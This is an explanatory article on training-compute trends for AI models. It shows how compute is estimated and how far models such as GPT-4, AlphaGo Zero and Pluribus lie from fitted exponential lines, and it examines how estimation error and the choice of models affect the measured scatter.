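# How far AI models deviate from the exponential trend in training compute

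## What is the training-compute trend, and what is a deviation from it?

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. During training, computers repeatedly adjust the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its output fits the training data. Researchers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single addition or multiplication. (FLOP/s is a measure of speed, in operations per second.) Training compute figures normally cover only the run that produced the finished model. They exclude failed attempts, smaller trial runs, and the computation done later when people use the model.

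Training compute has grown roughly exponentially since about 2010, meaning that it multiplies by about the same factor every year. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that keeps the largest public database of AI models, estimates that AlexNet, an image classifier from September 2012, took 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train. xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶. That is about a billion times as much in under thirteen years, or roughly a fivefold increase each year. Individual models lie well above or below this trend, though, and anyone extending it into the future needs to know by how much.

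### Estimating the compute

Developers often don't publish a model's training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it, usually by one of two methods. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, from Epoch AI, takes both largely from *AI and Compute*, a 2018 OpenAI analysis. The European Commission's guidelines on the EU's AI Act (2025) also list both.

One method is to count operations. Each time a piece of data goes through the network (the forward pass), every connection costs about two operations, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, in which the computer works out how to change each parameter, costs about twice as much again. For a language model, that makes six operations per parameter for every token, a token being a word or a fragment of one:

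C ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

This is a rule of thumb for dense networks, which use every parameter at every step. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so only those active parameters count.

The alternative is to start from the hardware:

C = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is the maximum on the manufacturer's data sheet, and utilisation is the fraction of it that a training run achieves. Epoch AI's *Estimation* notes put utilisation at 30–50% for large runs, because chips lose time waiting for memory and the network. Developers who report their chips and training time often leave out utilisation, so the estimator has to guess it. Epoch therefore prefers to count operations when it has enough information.

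Epoch AI's *Records*, a guide to the fields of the database, uses Llama 2-70B as its standard example. Meta released this language model in 2023 and documented it unusually well. It has 70 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 2 trillion tokens in a single pass. Counting operations gives 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. For the hardware estimate, Meta reported 1,720,320 hours of chip time on Nvidia's A100, which has a peak speed of about 3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Multiplying these two figures by 3,600 seconds per hour and a utilisation of 0.40 gives 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP, so the two estimates differ by 9%.

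Epoch's training-compute estimates are less certain for closed models such as GPT-4, for which it has to rely on secondhand reports. Its most speculative estimates may be off by a factor of about 30 in either direction.

### The fitted line and the residual

On a linear chart one metre tall, with Grok 4 at the top edge, GPT-4 would sit about 4 centimetres above the bottom, GPT-3 less than a millimetre, and AlexNet about a nanometre. GPT-3 and AlexNet would be too close together to tell apart. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal factors, so the stretch from 10²³ to 10²⁴ takes as much room as the stretch from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶. Anything that grows by a constant factor each year then traces a straight line. A factor of ten is one order of magnitude, or OOM.

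Logarithms also turn the hardware formula into a sum, which makes it easier to compare the sources of growth. Epoch AI looked at 63 models released since 2018 that were among the ten largest at the time. The number of chips grew about 1.7× a year, the speed of each chip 1.4× and the length of training 1.5×. In OOM per year, that is 0.23 + 0.15 + 0.18 = 0.56. The direct estimate of compute growth was 4.2× a year, or 0.62 OOM. The sum is slightly lower because developers don't disclose every factor for every model.

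To find the trend, researchers fit a straight line to the logarithms:

log₁₀ C = a + b·t + e

Here C is a model's training compute and t is its release date in years. The constant a sets the height of the line, and b is its slope in OOM per year. The residual e is the deviation, the gap in OOM between the model's compute and the line at its release date.

Papers quote the slope in different units. A slope of b OOM a year means a yearly growth factor of 10ᵇ and a doubling time of 12 × 0.301 / b months, where 0.301 is the base-10 logarithm of 2. For example, fivefold growth a year is 0.70 OOM a year, or a doubling every 5.2 months.

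| Growth per year | OOM per year | Doubling time | Time the trend takes to rise 0.5 OOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 0.30 | 12.0 months | 19.9 months |
| 4× | 0.60 | 6.0 months | 10.0 months |
| 5× | 0.70 | 5.2 months | 8.6 months |
| 6× | 0.78 | 4.6 months | 7.7 months |

The last column is a way of reading a residual as time. A model at +0.5 OOM used 10⁰·⁵, or about 3.2 times, as much compute as the line gives for its date. If the line rises fivefold a year, the trend needs another 8.6 months to get there, so the model is 8.6 months early. A model at −0.5 OOM used a bit under a third of the line's value and is late by the same amount. (Some papers work in natural logarithms, where 1 OOM is 2.303 units.)

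A model's deviation depends on the trend line it is measured against. If compute grows 4× a year from GPT-3 (3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, May 2020), the line reaches 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP by GPT-4's release in March 2023. GPT-4, at an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is 0.15 OOM above that line. If compute grows 5× a year, the line reaches 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and GPT-4 is 0.12 OOM below it. Epoch AI did a similar calculation in 2024 and took the closeness of both results to GPT-4's estimated compute as support for a growth rate of 4–5× a year. That seems a fair check on the slope, but a deviation of about 0.1 OOM can change sign with the analyst's choice of line, so it can't support much of a conclusion.

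### Measuring the scatter

Two numbers usually describe how tightly the models as a group follow the line. R² is the share of the variation in log compute that the line accounts for. It is 1 if every model lies exactly on the line and 0 if knowing the release date doesn't help predict compute. The residual standard deviation is the typical size of the residuals, in OOM. If the residuals follow a bell curve, about two thirds of models lie within one standard deviation of the line. If the standard deviation is 0.5 OOM, those models have between about a third and three times the compute that the line gives.

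The residual standard deviation is a better measure of scatter than R², which also depends on how many years the data cover. Over a long period, the trend produces most of the variation, so R² is high even if the models scatter just as widely around the trend. For example, *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) reports an R² of 0.70 for 98 models from 2010 to 2022, but only 0.33 for the 79 models from 2016 onwards, a period half as long.

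The growth rate can be estimated precisely even when individual models deviate widely from the trend. Epoch AI fitted a line to 428 models from 2010 to 2025 and estimated growth of 4.7× a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 4.3× to 5.2×. That interval reflects uncertainty in the slope, and it narrows as more models are added, however scattered they are. The fit had an R² of 0.60, so release date left 40% of the variation unexplained.

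### Which models are in the data

Nearly all of these numbers come from one Epoch AI database, which grew out of the 123 milestone systems that Sevilla and colleagues collected. It now lists 3,731 models, of which 1,429 have a compute figure. In its *Inclusion* notes, Epoch AI describes the coverage as most thorough for language and vision models since 2018, fair for those between 2010 and 2018, and quite sparse before that.

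Most published trend lines use a subset, and the choice of subset changes both the slope and the scatter. The broadest one in common use is the notable models, of which there are 1,128. A model is notable if it meets at least one of Epoch's criteria:

- more than 5,000 citations
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or above 1% of the most expensive training run to date if that is more
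- more than a million monthly users
- a state-of-the-art result, typically on a recognised benchmark
- historical significance

Epoch's staff can also add a model of similar standing at their discretion. Epoch's 2024 analysis used earlier rules, under which 1,000 citations were enough and cost was not a criterion. Under both sets of rules, a small academic model with the best score on a niche benchmark qualifies alongside GPT-4, however little compute it took. This alone guarantees a lot of scatter in the training compute of listed models.

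Frontier models are those that ranked among the top N by training compute on the day of their release. N is 10 in the 2024 analysis and 5 in some of Epoch's newer work. The choice of N hardly affects the slope. For every N from 5 to 20, estimated growth between 2010 and May 2024 was between 5.15× and 5.44× a year. The training compute of notable models grew more slowly over the same period, at 4.1× a year. A stricter category is record-setting models, which used more training compute than any model before them. Epoch prefers the top-N rule for trend-fitting partly because it is less sensitive to outliers than the definition of large models in its 2022 work. Any such rule also excludes models far below the top, so training compute varies less among frontier models than across the whole field.

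The current headline growth rate for frontier language models is 5× a year. On Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard (version of 5 November 2026), training compute for the top five has grown at that rate since 2020, or about 10,000× in total. Elsewhere, Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4× to 6× for the rate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also uses 5×, and projects that if the trend continued until 2030, the most compute-intensive models could take roughly 3,000 times as much compute as today's, which is five years of growth at 5×. Five years at 4× or 6× would instead give about 1,000 or 7,800 times as much, so even a modest disagreement about the growth rate soon matters more than most disagreements about where a single model lies.

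### Spread and unevenness

People who call the trend volatile can mean two things. One is the spread in training compute among models released at the same time. Epoch AI dates both GPT-4 and Falcon-40B, a language model from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, to 15 March 2023, but GPT-4 took nearly 90 times as much compute. A change in the trend could not explain that gap, because the trend line has only one value for that day.

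The other is the unevenness of the frontier's own movement from year to year. The largest training run in Epoch's list at the end of each year went up like this:

| End of | Largest model so far | FLOP | Change over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | – |
| 2021 | FLAN 137B | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | +0.81 OOM |
| 2022 | Minerva | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | +0.13 OOM |
| 2023 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | +1.27 OOM |
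| 2024 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 0 |
| 2025 (to September) | Grok 4 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | +1.00 OOM |

With steady fivefold growth, every row would have been +0.70. The usual measure of this unevenness is annual volatility (K), the standard deviation of the year-to-year changes in log value.

Neither kind of volatility implies the other. The record could rise steadily while all other models were scattered over five orders of magnitude below it. K would then be close to zero, but the residual standard deviation of the whole field would be very large. Or every laboratory could train models of the same size and increase that size together every third year. There would then be hardly any spread on a given day, but the frontier would rise in large jumps. A regression on all notable models combines both kinds of volatility in its residuals, and the spread among models tends to mask the unevenness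 of the frontier's growth.

The record also can't fall. Until a model beats it, the gap between the record and a fivefold annual trend widens by 0.70 OOM a year, and then a single release can close it. Gemini 1.0 Ultra held the record from December 2023 until xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, a little over fourteen months later. Fivefold annual growth would have added 0.84 OOM in that time, and Grok 3, at an estimated 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, came in 0.85 OOM above Gemini. An analyst measuring from Gemini would have found the record more than three quarters of an OOM below the trend in January 2025, and almost no deviation a month later.

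## How far do individual models lie from the fitted line?

According to the fits in Epoch AI's 2024 analysis, a typical notable model differs from the trend line by a factor of about 60, and a typical frontier model by a factor of about 7. Those gaps equal nearly three years of trend growth for notable models and about fourteen months for frontier models. A few models are much further from the line. Older estimates put the training compute of DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero at about 2,000 times the trend value for its date, and that of the poker program Pluribus at about one twenty-thousandth of the trend value.

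### From R² to a typical residual

Sevilla and colleagues report R² for their 2022 fits but not the residual standard deviation. It is possible to work back from one to the other. The trend contributes b² × Var(t) to the variation in log compute, where b is the slope and Var(t) is the variance of the release dates. The scatter contributes s², the square of the residual standard deviation. That gives:

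R² = b² × Var(t) / (b² × Var(t) + s²)

The paper gives R², the doubling time and the number of models in each period. The last column shows the values of s that the equation gives if releases were evenly spaced within 2010–2011, within 2012–2015 and from 2016 to early 2022.

| Models | Number | R² | Slope (OOM per year) | Implied typical residual (OOM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, 2010–2022 | 98 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 1.3 |
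| All, 2012–2022 | 91 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 1.3 |
| All, 2016–2022 | 79 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 1.4 |
| Regular-scale, 2016–2022 | 60 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 1.1 |
| Large-scale, 2016–2022 | 19 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.4 |

R² falls by more than half over the first three rows, but the typical residual stays at 1.3 or 1.4 OOM, a factor of 20 to 25. Leaving out just seven models from 2010 and 2011 lowers R² from 0.70 to 0.58, because those early models used very little compute and supplied much of the variation that the trend accounts for.

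R² falls from 0.70 to 0.33 when the data start in 2016 instead of 2010, mostly because the release dates are less spread out. Their standard deviation drops from about 3.0 years to 1.8, which would lower R² to about 0.45 even if the slope and scatter stayed the same. The slightly flatter slope in the later period lowers it to 0.36, and wider scatter accounts only for the remaining drop to 0.33. The low R² is therefore not evidence that training compute became less predictable after 2016.

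The last two rows split the 79 recent models into large-scale models, which are at least 0.76 standard deviations above others of their time in log compute, and regular-scale models, which are the rest. Each group fits its own line better than the two together fit a single line. The large-scale models lie within about 0.4 OOM (a factor of 2.7) of their line, partly because models picked from the top of the range have less room to differ.

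A high R² can also mislead when there are few models. Sevilla and colleagues fitted a line to the seven large-scale models from September 2015 to December 2017 and got an R² of 0.95, one of the best fits in the paper, with compute doubling every 3.0 months. For the 15 large-scale models from then until February 2022, the doubling time was 8.7 months, so extending the earlier line would have greatly overestimated later compute.

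### The errors in Epoch AI's fits

For its 2024 fits, Epoch AI reports a more direct measure of scatter, the mean squared error (MSE) from ten-fold cross-validation. It divided the models into ten groups, fitted the line to nine of them, and measured how far the models in the remaining group lay from that line. It repeated this until each group had been left out once. The square root of the MSE is the typical residual. Because each line is fitted without the models it is tested on, overfitting can't make this residual look smaller.

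The published tables don't include the base of the logarithms used. For notable models the mean squared error is 3.27, which makes the typical residual a factor of 64 if the logs are base 10, but only a factor of 6 if they are natural logs.

Comparing models released within a single year shows whether the variance of 3.27 is in base-10 or natural logs, because the trend has little time to move them apart. Epoch AI's list of models and their hardware has compute figures for 24 models from 2018 and 38 from 2019. The variance of their base-10 logs is 3.2 for 2018 and 3.5 for 2019. In natural logs these variances would be about 17 and 18, so the 3.27 must be in base 10. The 2018 models range from 9.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, for a small language model from KU Leuven and Apple, to nearly nine million times as much, 8.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, for one of Facebook's image classifiers.

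With the base known, the errors convert as follows. All of these fits are simple exponentials with a single growth rate.

| Models in the fit | Growth per year | MSE | Typical residual (OOM) | As a factor | Years of trend growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models, 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1× | 3.27 | 1.81 | 64 | 2.9 |
| Notable language models since June 2017 | 9.5× | 2.96 | 1.72 | 53 | 1.8 |
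| Google DeepMind's top models | 4.9× | 1.37 | 1.17 | 15 | 1.7 |
| Frontier models (top 10) | 5.3× | 0.74 | 0.86 | 7.2 | 1.2 |
| Frontier models without AlphaGo Master and Zero | 5.3× | 0.53 | 0.73 | 5.3 | 1.0 |
| Top 10 language models since June 2017 | 10× | 0.51 | 0.71 | 5.2 | 0.7 |

Suppose the fitted line for notable models is at 10²³ FLOP on some date. If the residuals follow a bell curve, about two thirds of the notable models released around then will have used between 1.6 × 10²¹ and 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a roughly 4,000-fold range. For frontier models, the same calculation gives a range of about 50-fold, which is still wide but narrow enough to distinguish models two generations apart.

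The top ten language models have almost the same residual in OOM as the frontier models excluding the two AlphaGo systems. That residual equals a year of growth for the frontier models but under nine months for the language models, because the language line is much steeper. It is steeper partly because language models were catching up with the frontier. At the growth rate since 2020, 5× a year, 0.71 OOM is again about a year.

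The error estimates are uncertain. For the frontier models, Epoch AI's 90% interval for the MSE is 0.47 to 0.97, which corresponds to a root-mean-square error of 0.69 to 0.98 OOM. Without the AlphaGo systems, the root-mean-square error is 0.62 to 0.82 OOM. These intervals overlap, so small differences between the bottom three rows may not be meaningful. The gap between notable and frontier models is clearer, since the interval for notable models is 1.69 to 1.91 OOM. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* also reports that a line growing 4.8× a year explains 91% of the variation (R²) among frontier models, compared with 60% among notable models.

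Google DeepMind's top models are more scattered than the frontier of the entire field, partly because a model only had to rank in the top ten among the company's own releases to count. A company can publish models trained with modest compute for years and then a very large one, whereas the field's top ten fills up with models from whoever is using the most compute at the time. The MSE for Google DeepMind's models is also very uncertain, with an interval from 0.75 to 1.86. OpenAI's flagship GPT models are an even smaller sample, and a line through all five gives growth of 10.9× a year, with an interval from 4× to 63×.

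### Some well-known models against one line

Sevilla and colleagues' fit to all 98 models from 2010 to 2022 provides a line to measure particular models against. It rises from 10¹⁵ FLOP at the start of 2010 to 6 × 10²² in early 2022, which makes it approximately

log₁₀ C = 15.0 + 0.645 × (t − 2010)

The paper rounds both endpoints, so the line's height could be wrong by up to about 0.2 OOM in the early years. AlexNet dates from the end of September 2012, 2.75 years after the start of 2010, so the line's value is 15.0 + 0.645 × 2.75 = 16.77, or 5.9 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. AlexNet used 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which has a logarithm of 17.67, so its residual is +0.90. The other rows use the same calculation, with compute figures from Epoch AI's list except for AlphaGo Zero, which uses an older estimate.

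| Model | Release | Compute (FLOP) | Line (FLOP) | Residual (OOM) | Years early or late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Sep 2012 | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ | 5.9 × 10¹⁶ | +0.9 | 1.4 early |
| GNMT | Sep 2016 | 6.6 × 10²¹ | 2.2 × 10¹⁹ | +2.5 | 3.8 early |
| Transformer | Jun 2017 | 7.4 × 10¹⁸ | 6.3 × 10¹⁹ | −0.9 | 1.4 late |
| AlphaGo Zero (older estimate) | Oct 2017 | 2.1 × 10²³ | 1.1 × 10²⁰ | +3.3 | 5.1 early |
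| AlphaGo Zero (current estimate) | Oct 2017 | 6.5 × 10²⁰ | 1.1 × 10²⁰ | +0.8 | 1.2 early |
| Pluribus | Jul 2019 | 6.6 × 10¹⁶ | 1.4 × 10²¹ | −4.3 | 6.7 late |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 5.1 × 10²¹ | +1.8 | 2.8 early |
| GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²³ | +1.8 | 2.8 early |

GNMT was Google's neural translation system. The Transformer, also from Google, introduced the network design that most language models now use. It was trained with about a ninth of the compute given by the fitted line, so a model can be influential without a large training run. Still, most well-known models are above the line, because the line is fitted to a set of models that includes many small academic projects.

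GPT-4 took almost 70 times as much compute as GPT-3, but the line rose by nearly the same factor between their releases, so the two models have the same residual. GPT-4's date is about a year past the end of the fitted data, so its residual depends on the assumption that the line continued unchanged. Falcon-40B, listed under the same date as GPT-4, is 0.1 OOM below the 2022 line, which is close to the expected compute for a notable model.

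The height of the fitted line depends on which models are included. Epoch AI's newer list has many more small models than the one used for the 2022 line. Its 24 models from 2018 have a geometric mean of 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than a hundredth of the 2022 line's value for the middle of that year. A line fitted to the newer list would be lower, at least around 2018, and the famous models of that time would be even further above it.

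### How much of an outlier was AlphaGo Zero?

AlphaGo Zero has two rows because its compute estimate has fallen by a factor of about 300. In an earlier analysis of large-scale models, Epoch AI described AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero as the first models above 10²³ FLOP, with more than ten times the compute of any earlier model. Sevilla and colleagues cite a 2021 finding by Alex Lyzhov that GPT-3 took only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, which implies about 2.1 × 10²³ FLOP for AlphaGo Zero. Epoch AI's list now gives 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

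The new figure probably leaves out the games that AlphaGo Zero played against itself to produce its training data, which took most of the compute. DeepMind updated the final network on 3.1 million batches of 2,048 board positions. At roughly 10¹¹ operations per position, that comes to 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, not counting the games. AlphaGo Zero is the main outlier of the 2010s if the games count as training, but otherwise it is an ordinary large model for its year, 0.8 OOM above the 2022 line.

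Even on the older estimate, the model stands out less among notable models than its reputation suggests. Its residual of 3.3 OOM is about 2.5 times the typical residual of 1.3. If residuals followed a normal distribution, roughly one model in 170 would lie that far above the line, so finding one in a set of 98 isn't very surprising. Comparing it with models on the current list gives a similar result. The older estimate is 5.0 OOM above the average of 18 other models from 2017, but those models are more scattered, so the gap is 2.8 standard deviations.

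AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master are much more extreme outliers among frontier models. Leaving them out lowers the MSE of Epoch AI's frontier fit from 0.74 to 0.53. Judging by its other statistics, that fit covered about 90 models, so a drop of this size implies that the two systems lie roughly 3 orders of magnitude above the frontier line. This is about three and a half times the typical frontier residual, and under a normal distribution, only about one model in several thousand would lie that far above the line. Leaving out the pair also raised R² from 0.66 to 0.93 in Sevilla and colleagues' fit to the record-setting models of 2016 to 2022.

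### The shape of the scatter

Among notable models, the scatter looks fairly symmetric on a log scale. For the 24 models from 2018, the base-10 log of training compute has a mean of 18.3 and a median of 18.1. The lowest model is 3.3 orders of magnitude below the mean and the highest is 3.6 above it. Sixteen of the 24 lie within one standard deviation of the mean, about the share expected from a bell curve, but one year's models are a small sample.

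The thresholds that Sevilla and colleagues used provide another check on whether the deviations follow a bell curve. In a bell curve, 22% of values lie more than 0.76 standard deviations above the mean, and 19 of their 79 models from 2016 onwards, or 24%, were that high. They also excluded models more than two standard deviations below the average for their time. This removed 5 of the 123 systems in the full dataset, compared with about 3 expected from a bell curve. So the upper tail is about as heavy as a bell curve's, and the lower tail is perhaps slightly heavier. The excluded models often came from new areas of research such as poker and hide-and-seek. Pluribus, which lies more than three typical residuals below the line, is the kind of system this rule removes.

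Frontier residuals can't be symmetric in the same way, because the top-ten rule sets a minimum for a model's compute but no maximum. Large deviations at the frontier are therefore nearly all upward, as with the AlphaGo systems.

### Vision, language and games

Different kinds of AI might follow different lines, and Sevilla and colleagues fitted one for each domain. They calculated their intervals with a bootstrap, drawing 1,000 random samples of the models, with some models repeated and others missing, and fitting a line to each sample.

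| Domain | Models | Slope, with 95% interval (OOM per year) | Doubling time, with 95% interval (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | 25 | 0.6 (0.5 to 0.7) | 6.0 (5.1 to 7.4) |
| Language | 36 | 0.7 (0.6 to 1.0) | 4.8 (4.1 to 6.2) |
| Games | 13 | 0.8 (0.0 to 1.1) | 4.5 (−4.1 to 35.5) |
| Other | 19 | 0.5 (0.4 to 0.6) | 6.8 (5.8 to 8.2) |

Training compute for vision and language models grew steadily, at rates close to the overall one, but the two fields differed more in how much compute they used. In early 2022 the fitted line was at 2 × 10²³ FLOP for language and 6 × 10²¹ FLOP for vision, so an average language model used about 30 times as much compute as an average vision model.

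The interval for games looks absurd because a doubling time of −4.1 months would mean that compute halves every 4.1 months. Calculating the doubling time requires dividing by the slope, so the doubling time goes to infinity as the slope falls towards zero, then jumps to a huge negative number if the slope turns slightly negative. Some of the random samples evidently had a negative slope. The interval for the slope itself, which is easier to interpret, runs from no growth to more than tenfold growth a year.

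Sevilla and colleagues suggest that the data on games may be too sparse, that different games may be different domains, or that developers haven't pushed for scale in games as steadily as they have elsewhere. Sparse data probably isn't the whole explanation. The standard error of a slope is about s / (SD(t) × √n), where s is the scatter around the line, SD(t) is the standard deviation of the release dates and n is the number of models. For all 98 models, that is 1.3 / (3.0 × 9.9) = 0.04 OOM per year, which matches the published interval well. Thirteen models with the same scatter and spread of dates would have a standard error of 0.12, giving an interval of about 0.24 either side of the slope. The actual interval for games is more than twice as wide, so game-playing systems are probably more scattered than other models, unless their release dates are unusually bunched.

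The systems of 2019 fit that explanation. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft II, took 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP to train, according to Epoch AI's list. That is 1.7 million times as much as Pluribus, which appeared less than four months earlier. Three weeks after AlphaStar, DeepMind released MuZero, which learns games without being given the rules. MuZero took less than a two-thousandth of AlphaStar's compute.

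Differences between domains account for only a small part of the scatter among notable models. Fitting the trend to language models alone lowers Epoch AI's mean squared error only from 3.27 to 2.96, whereas fitting it to the ten largest models at any time, whatever their domain, lowers it to 0.74. Most of the scatter comes from differences in size between projects of the same kind. In late August 2018, researchers at Facebook and Google published a translation model trained on 128 chips with 4.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A small language model from KU Leuven and Apple, published four weeks later, used about 490,000 times less compute.

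## How much of the scatter comes from estimation and selection?

If most compute estimates are right to within a factor of two, estimation error accounts for about 1% of the measured variance among notable models and 4% among frontier models. The errors are probably much larger for recent closed models. Which models are counted affects the scatter more. Keeping only the top quarter of a bell curve halves its standard deviation, and frontier models scatter roughly half as much as notable models.

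### How much estimation error adds

Sevilla and colleagues expected most of their figures to be accurate within a factor of about two, because their two estimation methods differed by about that much on the few papers where they tried both. They included this uncertainty in their confidence intervals by multiplying each estimate in the bootstrap by a random number drawn log-uniformly from between ½ and 2, which was as likely to raise the estimate as to lower it.

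On a log scale, such an error is spread evenly between −0.301 and +0.301 OOM. The standard deviation of an even spread is its width divided by √12:

0.602 / √12 = 0.17 OOM

Squaring that gives a variance of 0.03. Variances from independent sources add, so this figure is directly comparable to the mean squared errors of Epoch AI's 2024 fits, which are also in base 10. It is 4% of the 0.74 for frontier models and 1% of the 3.27 for notable models. With perfect estimates, the typical frontier residual would fall only from 0.86 to 0.84 OOM.

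But a factor of two is optimistic for many models. Epoch AI labels each record in its database Confident, Likely or Speculative, and each label stands for a 90% interval. The table shows how much of the scatter estimation errors would explain if every model in the fit had the same label. It converts the intervals into variances by assuming that the errors follow a bell curve.

| Accuracy of every estimate | Standard deviation (OOM) | Variance | Share of notable-model error | Share of frontier-model error |
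|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within a factor of 2 (log-uniform) | 0.17 | 0.03 | 1% | 4% |
| Confident (±3×) | 0.30 | 0.09 | 3% | 12% |
| Likely (±10×) | 0.61 | 0.37 | 11% | 50% |
| Speculative (±31×) | 0.91 | 0.83 | 25% | 112% |

The last figure is impossible if the errors are independent of the true values, because the errors alone would produce more scatter than the fit contains. So either few models in the 2024 frontier fit were Speculative, or the true errors are smaller than the label implies. The labels probably overstate the uncertainty in compute for some models. Each record has one label for compute, parameter count and dataset size, and it reflects the least certain of the three, so a model with well-documented compute but a guessed parameter count can be labeled Speculative.

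Errors that all models share don't add scatter. If everyone assumed 40% utilisation and the truth was 30%, the whole trend line would be too high, but the residuals would stay the same. An assumption that became steadily more wrong would change the line's slope. Among the 22 large models for which Epoch AI found utilisation figures, utilisation rose by about 1.1× a year. Assuming a constant value would therefore miss about 0.04 OOM of growth a year in models whose compute was estimated from hardware.

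### Guessing compute from benchmark scores

For many closed models, there is too little information to count operations or chip hours. Around mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models that it believed had used at least 10²⁵ FLOP. It rated the estimates for nine as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and ten as speculative. Eight of the speculative ones had no compute figure. Nine of the 25 figures on the list were based wholly or partly on the models' benchmark performance.

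This method, called imputation, starts with models whose compute is known. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve to these models' scores as a function of training compute. It then uses the curve to find the amount of compute at which a typical model would get the closed model's score. The final estimate is the median across all available benchmarks, sometimes combined with what Epoch AI knows about the developer's hardware or spending.

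To test the method, Epoch AI left out models with known compute and estimated their compute from the remaining models. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. The largest published error was for DeepSeek-V2, which scored like a model with 4.6 times its compute. The seven published comparisons have a root-mean-square error of 0.36 OOM, or a variance of 0.13. This variance is four times the variance from a factor-of-two error, and 17% of the mean squared error for frontier models.

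Imputation may well make the measured scatter smaller, rather than 17% larger. Suppose two companies release chatbots with identical scores in the same month, but one used 10²⁵ FLOP and the other wasted a lot of compute and used 10²⁶. Imputation gives both the same figure, so a real gap of 1 OOM disappears. Competing companies tend to release models of similar quality at the same time, so their imputed compute will tend to be similar too, and the models will look closer to the trend than they are.

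Imputation may, for example, have moved OpenAI's GPT-4.5 down towards the models of the previous year. Its imputed figure on the 2025 list is 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than twice that of the older GPT-4o. But in its notes on another model, Epoch AI groups GPT-4.5 with Grok 3 as a "next-generation" model, and the same list puts Grok 3 at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. (Epoch AI's newer figure for Grok 3 is 3.5 × 10²⁶.) If GPT-4.5 took about as much compute as the list gives for Grok 3, its imputed figure is nearly 0.9 OOM too low.

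The list as a whole is weaker evidence. The seven wholly imputed figures span a factor of 4 and the nine high-precision figures span a factor of 46, but Grok 3 accounts for nearly all of the difference. Without it, the high-precision figures span only a factor of 5.

Imputation can also push a model away from the trend. Developers learn to get the same score from less compute, so a curve fitted to older models overestimates the compute of a newer one. Epoch AI therefore fitted its curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. It didn't impute compute for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, because that model came out later than the others, or for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, because they do a lot of extra computation when answering. These models have no compute figure, so the measured scatter doesn't include them.

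### Which models get counted

The notable-model data became much more scattered as the database grew. The 2022 fit covered 98 models from 2010 onwards and had an implied residual of about 1.3 OOM. By May 2024, Epoch AI had 333 compute estimates for the period since 2010, and the typical residual was 1.8 OOM, so the variance had nearly doubled, from 1.7 to 3.3. The two extra years and the different way of measuring the error may explain some of the increase, but the increase is about fifty times the variance that a factor-of-two estimation error adds.

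Sevilla and colleagues had predicted part of this. They expected a larger dataset to include more of the less-cited papers, which tend to describe experiments that use less compute. If those papers were spread evenly over time, they would lower the trend line without changing its slope. The slope did stay about the same, at 4.4× a year in the 2022 analysis and 4.1× in 2024.

Even the larger database leaves out many small models, because a model that wasn't expensive enough to count as notable on that basis has to qualify in some other way. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reports that at least 324 models likely used more than 10²³ FLOP. Only 156 of these were notable, and only 84 of those had a compute estimate. Coverage is good near the frontier, so most of the missing models are probably well below it. Including them would widen the scatter further.

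The gaps are also larger for recent years. Citations take time to build up, so Sevilla and colleagues couldn't apply their usual criteria to models from 2020 onwards and chose those subjectively. Epoch AI has the same problem, because a large model is notable on release for its cost, while a small one may take years to gain enough citations or users. The number of notable models with known compute has fallen slightly since 2021, which Epoch AI thinks is mostly due to gaps in coverage. Until more small models qualify, recent data will contain too many large ones, which makes the recent scatter look too narrow and the trend line too steep.

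Sevilla and colleagues also narrowed the scatter by excluding models with unusually little compute. They picked these outliers by eye, then set a threshold of two standard deviations to match. They kept the high outliers because they were interested in the models that push compute upwards.

The rule removed very few systems, but even a few extreme models have a large effect on the variance. Cutting off a bell curve two standard deviations below the mean lowers its variance by 11%. The poker program Pluribus is 4.3 OOM below the 2022 line. Adding one model that far below the line to the 98 in the fit would raise the variance by about 0.17, more than five times as much as a factor-of-two error in every estimate would.

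Commercial secrecy keeps models of all sizes out of the data. By April 2024, Epoch AI had confirmed 81 models above 10²³ FLOP and knew of another 86 that might qualify, but it lacked the details to confirm them. These included Anthropic's Claude 3 and OpenAI's video generator Sora. Security companies such as Darktrace rarely disclose anything about their models, and a laboratory can train a large model without announcing it. It is hard to tell whether including these models would widen the scatter. Undisclosed flagship models would mostly lie near the top of the range, but models in business software could lie anywhere in it.

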